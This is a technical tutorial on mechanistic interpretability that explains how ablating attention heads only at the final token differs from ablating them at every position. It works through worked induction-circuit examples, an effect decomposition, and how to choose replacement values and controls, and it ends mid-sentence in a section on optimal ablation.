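# Ablating attention heads at the final token position or at every position: what each measures and how to isolate effects that pass through earlier tokens

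## How a head's output at one token reaches the prediction at another

Mechanistic interpretability explains the behaviour of neural networks by examining and altering their internal parts. In transformer language models, one such part is the attention head, which copies information from one place in a text to another. Researchers often test whether a head matters for some behaviour by ablating it. They replace the head's output with a value that carries no information about the current prompt and measure how the model's prediction changes.

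A head produces a separate output at every token of the prompt. Some experiments replace only the output at the last token, where the model predicts what comes next, while others replace the outputs at every token. The two methods can give different results for the same head because its output at an early token can affect the final prediction through other heads.

### Tokens, positions and the residual stream

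A language model first splits its prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and numbers their positions. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". If each word and the full stop count as one token, the first "cat" is at position 2, "sat" is at position 3 and the second "cat" is at position 9. Position 9 is the final position, written T below, and positions 1 to 8 are the earlier positions. At T the model predicts the next token, and a model that can repeat patterns will favour "sat".

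The model keeps a vector at each token position, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth, this vector is the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. A layer usually contains several attention heads, which work in parallel, and one multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network. A component "reads" the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and "writes" to it by adding a vector.

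An MLP uses the stream at only one position, as does the normalisation step that rescales the stream before it enters a component. A model with no attention heads would therefore have to predict each next token from the current token alone. At position 9, it would have the word "cat" but no information about what followed "cat" the last time.

### What an attention head computes

A head derives three vectors from the stream at each position: a query, a key and a value. Let $x_s$ be the normalised stream at position $s$ as it enters the head's layer. Then

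$$q_s = W_Q x_s, \qquad k_s = W_K x_s, \qquad v_s = W_V x_s,$$

where training has fixed the three matrices. The head's output at position $t$ is

$$o_t = W_O \sum_{s \le t} a_{ts}\, v_s, \qquad a_{ts} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_r / \sqrt{d})},$$

with $d$ the length of the key vectors. The weights $a_{ts}$ are positive and sum to one, so the sum is a weighted average of the values at positions up to $t$. The matrix $W_O$ then converts this average into a vector of the stream's size. A head "attends to" position $s$ from position $t$ when $a_{ts}$ is large. Queries and keys fix the weights, and values fix what the head moves.

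The condition $s \le t$ is the causal mask. In a table of the weights with a row for each $t$ and a column for each $s$, the mask makes every entry above the diagonal zero. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes the attention pattern as a lower triangular matrix for this reason. Position 3 can draw on positions 1, 2 and 3 but not on position 4. Information moves only forward, so a change at T leaves every earlier position unchanged.

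For an earlier position $s < t$, the stream $x_s$ enters the formula in two places only, the key $k_s$ and the value $v_s$. The query comes from $t$ itself. Since MLPs and normalisation never leave their own position, attention is the only operation in a standard transformer that carries information from one position to another. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, a study of which parts of a prompt reach a model's output, work out how much a head passes on. For a small change in the stream at $s$ they prove that

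$$\frac{\partial o_t}{\partial x_s} = a_{ts}\, W_O \left[ W_V + \frac{(v_s - \bar v_t)\, q_t^\top W_K}{\sqrt d} \right], \qquad \bar v_t = \sum_{r \le t} a_{tr} v_r .$$

The term containing $W_V$ is the change that arrives through the value. The other term is the change that arrives through the key, which shifts the head's attention towards or away from $s$. Both terms are multiplied by the weight $a_{ts}$, so if the head gives $s$ no weight, small changes at $s$ don't affect its output at $t$.

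An ablation is usually a large change, though. Replacing what an earlier head wrote at $s$ may change the key there enough that $s$ receives attention it did not receive in the normal run. A near-zero attention weight in the normal run is therefore weak evidence that replacing the output at $s$ would have no effect. Xu and colleagues prove a related result, that faint attention to part of a prompt does not guarantee that this part has no influence on the output.

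This account only partly covers some recent hybrid models. They replace some attention layers with state-space layers, which also move information across positions.

The number of layers also limits how many times in a row information can move between positions, though a single transfer can cover any distance that the head's attention spans. A head can read only what earlier layers have written, so each transfer uses up a layer, as Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) point out in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*. They use this limit to explain how a coding model stays on one sub-task over many tokens. In their account, the model repeatedly re-reads the task description because it has too few layers to pass a stored goal from token to token.

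### From the final position to the logits

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by an unembedding matrix $W_U$ to get the logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The model does this at every position, so it uses the final stream at position 3 to predict the token at position 4. It uses only the final stream at T to predict the token that follows the prompt.

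Because the stream is a sum, the logits are a sum too. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write out the decomposition, which in the present notation is

$$\text{logits} = W_U \Big( e_T + \sum_{\text{heads}} o_T + \sum_{\text{MLPs}} m_T \Big),$$

where $e_T$ is the embedding at T and $m_T$ is an MLP's output there. Every term belongs to position T. What a head wrote at position 3 does not appear in the sum at all, and it can affect the prediction only by having altered one of the terms that do.

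The equation leaves out the normalisation just before $W_U$, which divides the sum by a factor that depends on the sum's size. Researchers commonly approximate this factor as a constant, but Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, find that ablating a head can change it enough to move the logits noticeably.

Many experiments track the logit difference, the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer. In the cat example, it might be the logit of "sat" minus the logit of "ran". This difference determines the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. A single logit can't be interpreted on its own, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

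### Ablation and its effects

An ablation replaces the head's output with something else. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros, mean ablation uses the head's average output over a set of prompts, and resample ablation uses the same head's output on another prompt. Ferrando and colleagues prefer the word "intervention" for all of these because the experimenter replaces an activation rather than removing it, but the older term, "ablation", is still the common one.

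Whatever the value, the experimenter can let its consequences spread through the model or hold some of them back. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, give working recipes for the resulting measurements:

- **Total effect:** replace the head's output and recompute everything after it.
- **Direct effect:** run the model normally, then at the very end subtract the head's original output from the stream and add the replacement. No later component has had a chance to respond.
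- **Indirect effect:** replace the head's output and let later components respond, then at the very end take the replacement out and put the original back.

A little algebra shows how the measurements fit together. Let $h$ and $h'$ be the head's original and replacement outputs at T, and let $R$ and $R'$ be the sum of everything else in the final stream at T, in the normal run and in the ablated run. With the last normalisation factor held constant and absorbed into $W_U$, the change in the logits is

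$$W_U(R' + h') - W_U(R + h) = \underbrace{W_U(h' - h)}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{W_U(R' - R)}_{\text{indirect}} .$$

The direct and indirect parts can have opposite signs. Rushing and Nanda describe a head that directly adds 0.5 to the correct logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. An indirect effect offsets the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. If an ablation skips T, then $h' = h$ and the direct part of the equation is zero, so anything the head contributes from earlier positions is indirect.

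A head's rank or apparent function can depend on which effect one measures. Gould and colleagues studied a head in the model Pythia-1.4B that promotes the next item in an ordered series, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday". They sampled 128 passages of ordinary text, ablated the head, and measured how much each kind of prompt contributed to the head's reduction in prediction loss. With resample ablation, prompts that called for the next item accounted for 33% of the reduction by direct effect and 30% by total effect, but only 5.8% by indirect effect. Each percentage is a share within its own measurement, so the direct and indirect figures do not sum to the total. The results support the researchers' interpretation that the head does this job mostly by writing directly to the logits. The indirect figure is less informative about position because, when a replacement covers every position, it combines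 the effects of later components that respond at T with those of later heads that read altered information from earlier tokens.

### The routes from a head to the prediction

A head's output can reach the prediction at T in the following ways.

| Where the head writes | Path to the logits | Effect | Type of route |
|---|---|---|---|
| At T | Straight to the logits | Direct | Same-position |
| At T | Through later heads or MLPs at T | Indirect | Same-position |
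| At an earlier position | Through the keys or values of a later head that attends to that position | Indirect | Cross-position |

Every cross-position route is indirect, but an indirect route can also stay entirely at T. Subtracting the direct effect from the total effect therefore leaves the effects of both kinds of indirect route combined. Separating them requires a more selective method, such as path patching, which replaces a component's output only in the input to chosen later components.

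Effects that pass through a later head's query are the easiest to misinterpret. Elhage and colleagues distinguish the ways one head can feed another by whether the later head reads the earlier head's output in its query, key or value. Suppose a head writes at T, and a later head uses that output in its query at T. Ablating the first head at T may then make the later head attend to position 5 instead of position 3, and the later head will bring back different information. This is still a same-position route, because the later head reads the ablated head's output at T. A shift of attention among earlier tokens therefore doesn't prove that the ablated head had been writing anything useful at those tokens.

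In the cat example, the prediction at T depends on a head's output at an earlier position. Olsson and colleagues describe a pair of heads in different layers that together complete repeated patterns. The lower-layer head is a previous-token head, which copies information about each token into the next position. At position 3, the position of "sat", it writes that the preceding token was "cat". The higher-layer head is an induction head. Its query at T comes from the second "cat" and matches the key at position 3, which contains the information about the first "cat". The induction head therefore attends to position 3, copies "sat", and raises the logit of "sat" at T. The prediction thus depends on the previous-token head's output at position 3. That head also writes at T that "The" came before the second "cat", but the match doesn't use that information.

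Olsson and colleagues published a replication by Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research alongside their paper, and it supports this account in two-layer models without MLPs. Scherlis replaced the previous-token head's attention scores with an idealised pattern that attends exactly one token back, and this recovered 99% of the loss difference that ablating the head produced. He also found that the induction head's attention depended mainly on the previous-token head's output, which reached it through its keys.

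An ablation can also remove a head's effect through later heads' values while keeping its effect through their keys. Olsson and colleagues zeroed heads one at a time, and they distinguish two ways of doing so. A full ablation removes everything the head contributes, while a pattern-preserving ablation removes what it contributes to later heads' outputs but leaves their attention weights as they were in the normal run. A previous-token head that works through an induction head's keys therefore keeps that influence under a pattern-preserving ablation, even if the experimenter zeroes its output at every position.

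A head's depth limits which of these routes its output can take. No later head can read what a last-layer head writes at earlier positions, so replacing its output there cannot change the prediction at T. Heads in every later layer can read what a previous-token head in the first layer writes.

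## What final-position and all-position ablation each measure

Replacing a head's output at different positions can separate what the head contributes at the final position, T, from what it contributes through earlier positions. Final-position ablation replaces the output only at T, earlier-position ablation replaces it at every position except T, and all-position ablation replaces it at every position. Each ablation measures the total effect of the outputs it replaces.

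Final-position ablation therefore includes the head's influence on later components at T. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) uses a narrower measure, counting only each component's direct contribution to the logits at T.

### The decomposition

Let $M$ be the metric at T, such as the logit difference. For a single head, write it as $M(o_T, o_{<T})$, a function of the head's output at T and its outputs at all earlier positions. Primes mark replacement values. The effect of each ablation is the amount by which it lowers the metric:

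$$\begin{aligned}
\Delta_{\text{final}} &= M(o_T, o_{<T}) - M(o'_T, o_{<T}) \\
\Delta_{\text{earlier}} &= M(o_T, o_{<T}) - M(o_T, o'_{<T}) \\
\Delta_{\text{all}} &= M(o_T, o_{<T}) - M(o'_T, o'_{<T})
\end{aligned}$$

The all-position effect then splits into three parts,

$$\Delta_{\text{all}} = \Delta_{\text{final}} + \Delta_{\text{earlier}} + I,$$

where $I$ is the interaction. The equation holds by definition, since $I$ is whatever the first two terms leave over. Substituting the definitions shows what it measures:

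$$I = \big[M(o'_T, o_{<T}) - M(o'_T, o'_{<T})\big] - \big[M(o_T, o_{<T}) - M(o_T, o'_{<T})\big].$$

Both brackets measure the drop from ablating the earlier positions, the first with the output at T already ablated and the second with it intact. The interaction is zero if the two drops are equal.

Subtracting the final-position effect from the all-position effect gives $\Delta_{\text{earlier}} + I$, which is the effect of ablating the head's earlier outputs when its output at T is already ablated. Measuring $\Delta_{\text{earlier}}$ itself requires ablating only the earlier positions, which takes one more forward pass per prompt.

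One source of interaction is the attention score of a later head. Suppose the ablated head adds $u$ to a later head's query at T and $w$ to its key at an earlier position. Ignoring normalisation and scaling, the score is

$$(q+u)\cdot(k+w) = q\cdot k + u\cdot k + q\cdot w + u\cdot w .$$

Zeroing the head at T removes $u\cdot k$ and $u\cdot w$. Zeroing it at the earlier position removes $q\cdot w$ and $u\cdot w$. Zeroing it at both positions removes each of these three terms once. Adding the two separate effects therefore counts $u\cdot w$ twice, so the interaction in the score is $-u\cdot w$. The softmax, MLPs and normalisation steps are also nonlinear and can produce interactions of either sign.

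The metric can also create an interaction if it has a floor or a ceiling. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested Pythia 1B on prompts that state where two people live and then ask for one person's city. The model answered 49% of them correctly. Ablating any one of five heads raised accuracy by 13 to 23 points, so the separate gains add up to at least 65 points, but accuracy could rise by only 51. Ablating all five together raised it by 37.4 points. The ceiling must account for part of the shortfall. A logit difference has no floor or ceiling, so it is the safer metric for the decomposition.

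### Three invented results

The numbers in this table are invented. Each row gives the logit difference in the normal run and after each ablation, followed by the three effects and the interaction.

| Case | Normal | After final | After earlier | After all | $\Delta_{\text{final}}$ | $\Delta_{\text{earlier}}$ | $\Delta_{\text{all}}$ | $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both routes help | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.7 |
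| Opposite signs | 4.0 | 2.4 | 5.5 | 3.9 | 1.6 | −1.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Mutual backup | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 2.5 |

When both routes help, final-position ablation has an effect of 0.8, out of a total effect of 3.0. Subtracting would attribute 2.2 to the earlier positions, but ablating them alone has an effect of only 1.5. The remaining 0.7 can't be attributed to either set of positions alone, and any rule for dividing it between them would be a convention.

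If the two effects have opposite signs, the head's output at T supports the correct answer while its earlier outputs lead a later head to promote the wrong one. All-position ablation then lowers the logit difference by only 0.1, so a researcher who ran only that ablation would dismiss a head with two sizeable effects. Removing heads sometimes improves a real model's performance. Xu tested indirect-object identification, in which a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" calls for "Mary". Ablating a set of heads that attend to the previous token lowered Pythia 1B's accuracy by 82 points. The same kind of ablation raised the accuracy of OLMoE 1B-7B, a model that sends each token through a few of its many MLPs, by 26 points. Xu did not separate the effects by position, so these results do not show whether opposing effects also occur within one head.

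In the backup case, the head's output at T and its outputs at earlier positions can each supply the same information. Ablating only the output at T or only the earlier outputs changes little, so only all-position ablation shows how much the model relies on the head.

As with positions, the effects of ablating heads separately may not add up to the effect of ablating them together. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, trained a 51-million-parameter model to recall a code word from earlier in the text and found four heads in its first layer that do the retrieval. Ablating the heads one at a time lowered the model's 84.3% accuracy by 1.2, 3.6, 7.1 and 24.7 points, a total of 36.6. Ablating all four together lowered it by 69.2 points, so nearly half of the joint effect came from interaction between the heads.

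### One head and several heads

The decomposition assumes that an experimenter can set $o_T$ and $o_{<T}$ independently, which is always possible for a single head. The head computes its outputs at all positions in parallel from the stream that enters its layer. Replacing its earlier outputs changes only the stream that leaves the layer, so the head's own output at T stays the same. The causal mask prevents a replacement at T from changing the earlier outputs. The same reasoning applies to any group of heads within one layer.

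Heads in different layers are harder to separate. Suppose an experimenter ablates a head in layer 2 and a head in layer 5 at all earlier positions. At T, the layer-5 head attends to positions where the layer-2 head's output has changed, so its own output at T may change even though the experimenter didn't replace it. The earlier-position effect then includes damage to the group's output at T. This damage doesn't affect the all-position ablation, which overwrites the layer-5 head's output at T. The equation still holds, but the interaction now includes this mismatch and no longer has a clear meaning.

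To correct the earlier-position ablation, the experimenter records each ablated head's output at the final position T in the normal run and restores it while ablating the head at earlier positions. The final-position ablation needs no correction.

The same difficulty arises even for a single head in models that reuse their layers. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile et al., 2026) studies looped models, which apply a shared block of layers more than once in each forward pass. The main looped model has 28 distinct layers but applies eight of them twice, for an effective depth of 36. A head in the shared block has one set of weights but writes twice at each position, so its first write at an earlier position can change its second write at T. Kapl and colleagues count each application as a separate head and ablate it separately, which again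 separates a head's effect at T from its effect through earlier positions.

### The induction circuit on four tokens

The two ablations can give very different results on an induction circuit, the pair of heads that completes repeated patterns. In this example, an idealised two-layer model receives the tokens "tea cup jar cup". "Jar" followed the first "cup", so the circuit should predict "jar" after the second. The metric is the logit of "jar" minus the logit of "tea", and the numbers below are invented.

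1. The previous-token head in the first layer records at each position which token came before. At position 3 it writes "cup", and at position 4, which is T, it writes "jar".
2. The induction head in the second layer forms its query at T from the current token, "cup", and compares it with the record of the preceding token in each key. Position 3 matches and gets a score of 5, while the other positions get 0. The softmax then gives position 3 a weight of $e^5/(e^5+3) = 0.980$ and each other position a weight of 0.007.
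3. The induction head copies the tokens it attends to and raises each one's logit by 6 times its weight. The logit difference is $6 \times (0.980 - 0.007) = 5.84$.

Zeroing the previous-token head at T erases the record that "jar" came before the second "cup". None of the steps uses that record, so the logit difference stays at 5.84. Zeroing the head at every position also erases the record at position 3. All four scores become 0, each position gets a weight of 0.25, and the logit difference falls to 0. Zeroing the head only at earlier positions has the same result. The head's whole effect is therefore cross-position, and a final-position ablation measures none of it.

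Olsson and colleagues tested the role of the keys by giving each head a trainable parameter that mixes the previous position's key into the current one, so that one layer could do what ordinarily takes two. One-layer models normally develop little in-context learning, the ability to predict later tokens better by using earlier ones, but with this change they did develop it. The experiment concerns what models learn in training and is not an ablation, but it fits the view that an earlier layer's contribution to the circuit is the information it writes at earlier tokens.

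In trained models, ablating a previous-token head only at T may still have a small effect. Olsson and colleagues define induction heads broadly enough to include ones that match several recent tokens instead of only the current one. To match the last two tokens, an induction head needs the preceding token in its query at T, and a previous-token head can supply it by writing at T. Ablating that head at T would then weaken the match.

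A pattern-preserving ablation would hide the previous-token head's effect even when applied at every position, although *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) reports similar results from full and pattern-preserving ablations in its experiments.

### Heads in the last layer

The induction head in the example behaves in the opposite way. Ablating it at T removes the full 5.84, and ablating it at earlier positions removes nothing, because it is in the last layer. The same pattern holds for any last-layer head in a standard transformer.

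No later head can read the earlier outputs $o_{<T}$. They also cannot affect the other heads in the layer, which compute their outputs from the stream that enters it, and everything after those heads uses only the stream at T. The metric therefore does not depend on $o_{<T}$, whatever the replacement, and it follows that

$$\Delta_{\text{earlier}} = 0, \qquad I = 0, \qquad \Delta_{\text{final}} = \Delta_{\text{all}} .$$

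The equality holds only if both ablations use the same replacement value at T and the metric depends only on the logits there. Under these conditions, if the two ablations of a last-layer head give results that differ by more than rounding error, the experimental code has a bug. A likely bug is treating padding at the end of a short prompt as its last token.

Most induction heads in larger models are not in the last layer, so the equality does not apply to them. In Pythia 1B, Xu finds three induction heads in layers 4 and 7, and heads as late as layer 13 could read their output at earlier tokens.

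Similarly, ablating every head from some layer to the end of the model gives the same prediction whether the outputs are replaced only at T or at every position, because no head brings information to T from that layer on. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) describes an all-position experiment of this kind on three-digit additions that the model normally gets right. It zeroes all attention output from a chosen start layer to layer 32. Accuracy collapses if the start layer is 16 or lower and stays essentially the same if it is 17 or higher. The stream at T therefore holds everything the model needs from the earlier tokens by the end of layer 16.

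### An all-position test on three models

In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu tests the induction circuit in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B on 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens. Each sequence has random filler, a random pair of tokens A and B, more filler, and a second A at the end, after which the model should predict B. Xu identifies induction heads by how strongly they attend from the second A to B, and previous-token heads by how strongly they attend one token back. Xu ablates each chosen head by zeroing its part of the layer's attention output just before the output projection. The description has no position index, so this is an all-position ablation, which includes T.

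The table gives the share of correct predictions. The control is a random set of other heads from the same layers.

| Model | Normal | Induction heads ablated | Previous-token heads ablated | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 0.25% (3 heads) | 0.00% (8 heads) | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.05% (3 heads) | 0.00% (9 heads) | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 0.00% (4 heads) | 0.30% (8 heads) | 1.30% |

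Removing either set of heads almost eliminates correct predictions. Xu attributes this to the standard induction circuit, which would produce this result, but the test doesn't show whether the previous-token heads matter at B's position, at T, or both. Ablating them only at T would help distinguish these cases, because accuracy should stay near normal if the standard circuit is responsible. An ablation at earlier positions would also need to restore these heads' normal outputs at T, because they sit in several layers.

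The low baselines weaken the evidence further. The models do use the repetition, since guessing at random among the 9,900 possible tokens would succeed about 0.01% of the time, but they still fail on at least 95% of the sequences. OLMo 1B gets 20 of the 2,000 right in the normal run. Accuracy this close to zero also makes the decomposition uninformative. If a final-position and an earlier-position ablation each reduced Pythia 1B's accuracy from 4.05% to zero, an all-position ablation could not reduce it further, and the interaction would be −4.05 points regardless of how the circuit worked.

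The controls are weaker than they appear in the table. In OLMoE, ablating random heads causes a drop of 3.5 points, compared with 4.8 for the induction heads, so much of the latter drop may have little to do with induction. Xu also reports the same control figures for both tests, even though a control for eight or nine previous-token heads should involve more heads, and partly different layers, than a control for three or four induction heads. Xu then ablated a larger set of heads in Pythia 1B and drew eight more random control sets, for which accuracy after ablation ranged from 0.65% to 28.30%. The original control set in that check gave 36.05%, nine times the normal accuracy, and Xu could not find a consistent explanation. The direction of the main result matches what is known about induction, but the size of the drops is weak evidence of how much the heads contribute. The logit of B would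 be a more sensitive measure because it can keep falling after accuracy has reached zero.

### Generated answers

When a model writes an answer of several tokens, the final position moves. If the answer is "New York" and each word is one token, the model predicts "New" from position T. "New" then takes position T+1, and the model predicts "York" from there. T is now an earlier position, and ablating a head at T can alter keys and values there that heads in later layers read from T+1. The measured effect on "York" therefore includes some cross-position routes that the experiment excluded for "New".

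Whether the software stores the keys and values of past tokens can change the experiment without anyone noticing. Most programs do store them, and process only the newest token on each pass. If the code ablates "the last position" on every pass, the stored keys and values keep the effects of every past ablation, and the head's output is missing at T and at each later position so far. Without the stored keys and values, the program recomputes the whole sequence on each pass, and the same code ablates only the newest position. The head's output at T then returns to normal once the model has written its first token.

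When Kapl and colleagues test how well models learn a task from examples in the prompt, they ablate heads at the last prompt position and then at the newest position on each later forward pass. Their models generate up to five tokens per answer. By the time a model predicts the fifth token, the ablation covers five positions, four of them earlier than the current one.

The ablated and normal models are also harder to compare if they write different first tokens, because their later predictions then follow different text. An experimenter can avoid this by scoring only the first answer token, which also keeps T fixed, or by feeding both models the correct answer and scoring each token in turn.

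### Loss averaged over a text

Many studies measure how well a model predicts every token of a text and average the loss, the negative log-probability of the correct token. Every position $t$ then serves as the final position for the token at $t+1$ and as an earlier position for all tokens after that. If $\ell_t$ is the loss on the prediction made at $t$, the average over $N$ positions is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ell_t(o_t, o_{<t}),$$

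and each term has its own decomposition. A single all-position run measures the average of the all-position effects. Ordinary final-position ablation cannot produce the matching average in a single run, because an ablation at position 10 alters what later heads can read when they predict at position 20. It takes a separate run for each $t$ that ablates the head there and records only the loss at $t$. For long texts, a random sample of positions would keep the cost down.

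For a last-layer head the distinction disappears, because the two ablations have the same effect on each prediction. For a head in a lower layer, an average over a text always mixes the effects of the head's current and earlier outputs, and their proportions can change along the text. At $t = 50$ an all-position ablation has removed 49 earlier outputs, and at $t = 500$ it has removed 499.

This affects a common measure of in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues measure how much lower the loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th, and a larger drop indicates that the model makes more use of context. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) ablate induction heads and function vector heads, which carry information about the task demonstrated in the prompt. They score these ablations using both a similar token-loss comparison and accuracy on such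 tasks.

Kapl and colleagues replace the outputs of 9% of the heads with average values at every position of a 4,096-token context and measure the loss increase at each position. When they ablate the heads that behave most like induction heads, the loss increase grows with position, while for function vector heads it largely levels off. The growth could come from ablating the heads at the position of the prediction, since a longer text offers more repetitions to copy. It could also come from the increasing number of earlier positions where heads in later layers read altered information. Ablating the same heads only at $t$, for a few early and late values of $t$, would distinguish the two explanations.

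### A sweep over heads and positions

The simplest way to find out where a head's output matters is to ablate it at one position at a time. For each head and each position, the experimenter replaces that single output, runs the rest of the model and records the change in the metric at T. The results form a table with a row for each head and a column for each position. On the four-token example it looks like this:

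| Drop in logit difference | 1: "tea" | 2: "cup" | 3: "jar" | 4: "cup" (T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | 0 | 0 | 5.84 | 0 |
| Induction head | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.84 |

The column for T contains the final-position effects. A nonzero entry in any other column shows that the head's output at that token reaches the prediction through a head in a later layer, but it doesn't identify which one.

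Averaging over many prompts works only if each column means the same thing in every prompt. In Xu's prompts about the length of an event, which ask for a closing year later than the opening one, the opening decade is always at position 7 and the prediction at position 11, so the experimenter can average by position. Half of Xu's indirect-object prompts have the two names in one order and half in the other, so the experimenter should label the columns by role, such as "first mention of the subject", before averaging.

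Ablating every head at every position separately takes many runs on long prompts. Pythia 1B has 128 heads, so one of Xu's 256-token sequences would take 32,768 runs. The experimenter could reduce this to 640 by dividing the positions into five groups (the filler before A, the first A, B, the filler after B and the final A) and ablating each head at all the positions in a group at once. The experimenter can also skip the earlier positions for last-layer heads, where the effect is always zero.

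A sweep can miss information that a head writes at more than one position. In the longer example "tea cup jar tea cup jar cup", "jar" follows "cup" twice, so the induction head divides its attention between positions 3 and 6, and the logit difference is 5.86. Ablating the previous-token head at position 3 alone lowers the logit difference by only 0.13, because nearly all the attention shifts to position 6. Ablating the head at position 6 alone has the same small effect. Every entry in the head's row is close to zero, yet an earlier-position ablation removes the full 5.86.

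## Choosing the replacement value and the controls

If ablating a head at every position lowers the logit difference more than ablating it only at the final position T, the replacements at earlier positions must have affected T through later heads. This doesn't show that the model normally uses the head's output at those earlier positions. On a 256-token prompt, all-position ablation replaces 256 outputs instead of one, which may give later layers inputs unlike any in training. The extra drop may come from those unusual inputs, and some of it may come from an interaction between the replacements at T and those at earlier positions.

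### Lost information and false information

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can harm a prediction. Deletion removes information about the prompt that later components need. Spoofing inserts misleading information, so that later components treat the prompt as a different one or receive a combination of signals that no training text produced. Only the harm from deletion measures what the head contributes.

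The idealised induction circuit on "tea cup jar cup" shows the difference. The metric is now the logit of "jar" minus the logit of "cup", which is 5.80 in the normal run. Zeroing the previous-token head at every position makes the induction head attend equally to all four tokens, two of which are "cup", and the metric falls to −1.50.

Replacing the previous-token head's outputs with its outputs on "cup tea jar tea" lowers the metric to −5.88. Position 2 receives a false record that "cup" came before it, so the induction head attends there and copies the token there, "cup". Both ablations erase the useful record at position 3, and the additional drop of 4.38 comes from the false record at position 2.

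### Zero, mean and resample values

Replacing a head's output with zeros is easy, but that output may never be close to zero in a normal run. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) repeats an earlier objection that zero is an arbitrary point. For example, a head that writes the same vector at every position of every prompt carries no information about the prompt, yet later layers may depend on that vector.

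Zeroing such a head can also produce a misleading difference between the two ablations. Suppose a later head at T gives 5% of its attention to T and 95% to earlier positions. Through the later head's values alone, zeroing at T removes 5% of the constant vector's contribution, while zeroing at every position removes all of it, which is 20 times as much. Mean ablation would replace the vector with itself and correctly show no effect.

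Mean and resample ablation remove only what varies across the reference prompts, as Miller and colleagues point out, so the choice of reference prompts determines what the ablation measures. For example, a signal that the sentence calls for a name survives the ablation if the reference prompts are all indirect-object prompts, but not if they are ordinary text.

Resample ablation has the advantage of using outputs the head really produces, but the result depends on the donor prompt. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) used 15 donor prompts in *The Hydra Effect*, found substantial variation between them, and recommend averaging the effects over several donors. Mean ablation instead averages the head's outputs first and then runs the model once, which can give a different result because later layers are nonlinear.

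Another option is to take the replacement value from a counterfactual prompt, which matches the original token by token except where the relevant information appears. For indirect-object prompts, the experimenter can replace the original names with random ones. The replacement value is then consistent with most of the other inputs to later components. Li and Janson note that many tasks have no obvious matching prompt, and that the replacement value still depends on the original prompt, so it may preserve some of the information that the ablation should remove.

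Published studies differ in both the replacement value and the token positions they use. Miller and colleagues compare seven studies of model components, no two of which used the same overall method. Six used resample values and one used means. Three intervened at all token positions, three intervened at specific positions, and the seventh used specific positions to find its circuit and all positions to test it.

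### One mean or a mean for each position

A head's average output can differ greatly between positions. In the invented example below, prompts have ten tokens, and one component of the head's output vector averages 2.0 at T and 0.2 at each of the nine earlier positions. The table gives the average change each replacement makes to that component.

| Replacement | At T | At each earlier position |
|---|---|---|
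| Zero | −2.00 | −0.20 |
| One mean over all positions (0.38) | −1.62 | +0.18 |
| A separate mean for each position | 0 | 0 |
| The mean from T, used everywhere | 0 | +1.80 |

Using a separate mean for each position removes only the differences between prompts at that position. A single mean over all positions also removes the differences between positions, and the value it puts at the final position T comes mostly from earlier tokens. Per-position means are therefore the better default for testing whether a head carries information about the prompt. They are unsuitable for testing whether a head passes information about a token's position to later layers, because they preserve any signal that depends on position alone.

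The last row shows a mistake that is easy to make when extending final-position ablation code to all positions. The code may store only the mean output at T, and the experimenter may copy that mean to every position. If every prompt ends in "Answer:", with the colon as the last token, a previous-token head always writes at T that "Answer" came before. Copying the mean from T would mark every token as following "Answer". A large all-position effect would then be little evidence of what the head normally writes at earlier positions.

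Separate means for each position, like sweeps over positions, work only if each position has the same role in every prompt. If the prompts differ in length, the experimenter can group them by length or compute a mean for each role. The averages must exclude padding tokens.

Resample ablation is more flexible because the causal mask makes a head's output at each position independent of later tokens. The experimenter can therefore use the first 20 outputs from a 30-token donor without rerunning the model on a shortened text. If the donor's final token has a special role, the replacement at T should still come from that token. The final-position and all-position ablations must use the same value at T.

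### The first token

At position 1, a head can attend only to position 1, so its output there depends only on the first token. In many experiments every prompt begins with the same start marker, which makes this output identical across prompts. Replacing it with the mean for that position or with a donor prompt's output at that position therefore leaves it unchanged, but replacing it with zero or with a mean over all positions changes it.

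That change can have large effects because heads in many models give the first token much of their attention. Suppose a later head gives it 90% and divides the other 10% among the remaining tokens. If an ablation lowers the first token's attention score by 3, its share falls to 31% and the other tokens' share rises to 69%. The later head then moves almost seven times as much from those tokens to T, even though the ablation removed no information about the prompt.

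Sparing the first token prevents this damage and loses nothing if all prompts begin with the same token. Sparing a longer fixed opening, such as an instruction that every prompt repeats word for word, also loses nothing. If the prompts begin with different tokens, sparing the first token leaves some information in place, so a donor output or a mean is a better choice there.

### Optimal ablation

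Instead of choosing a replacement in advance, Li and Janson search for the constant vector that harms the model least. For a component with replacement value $a$, they define

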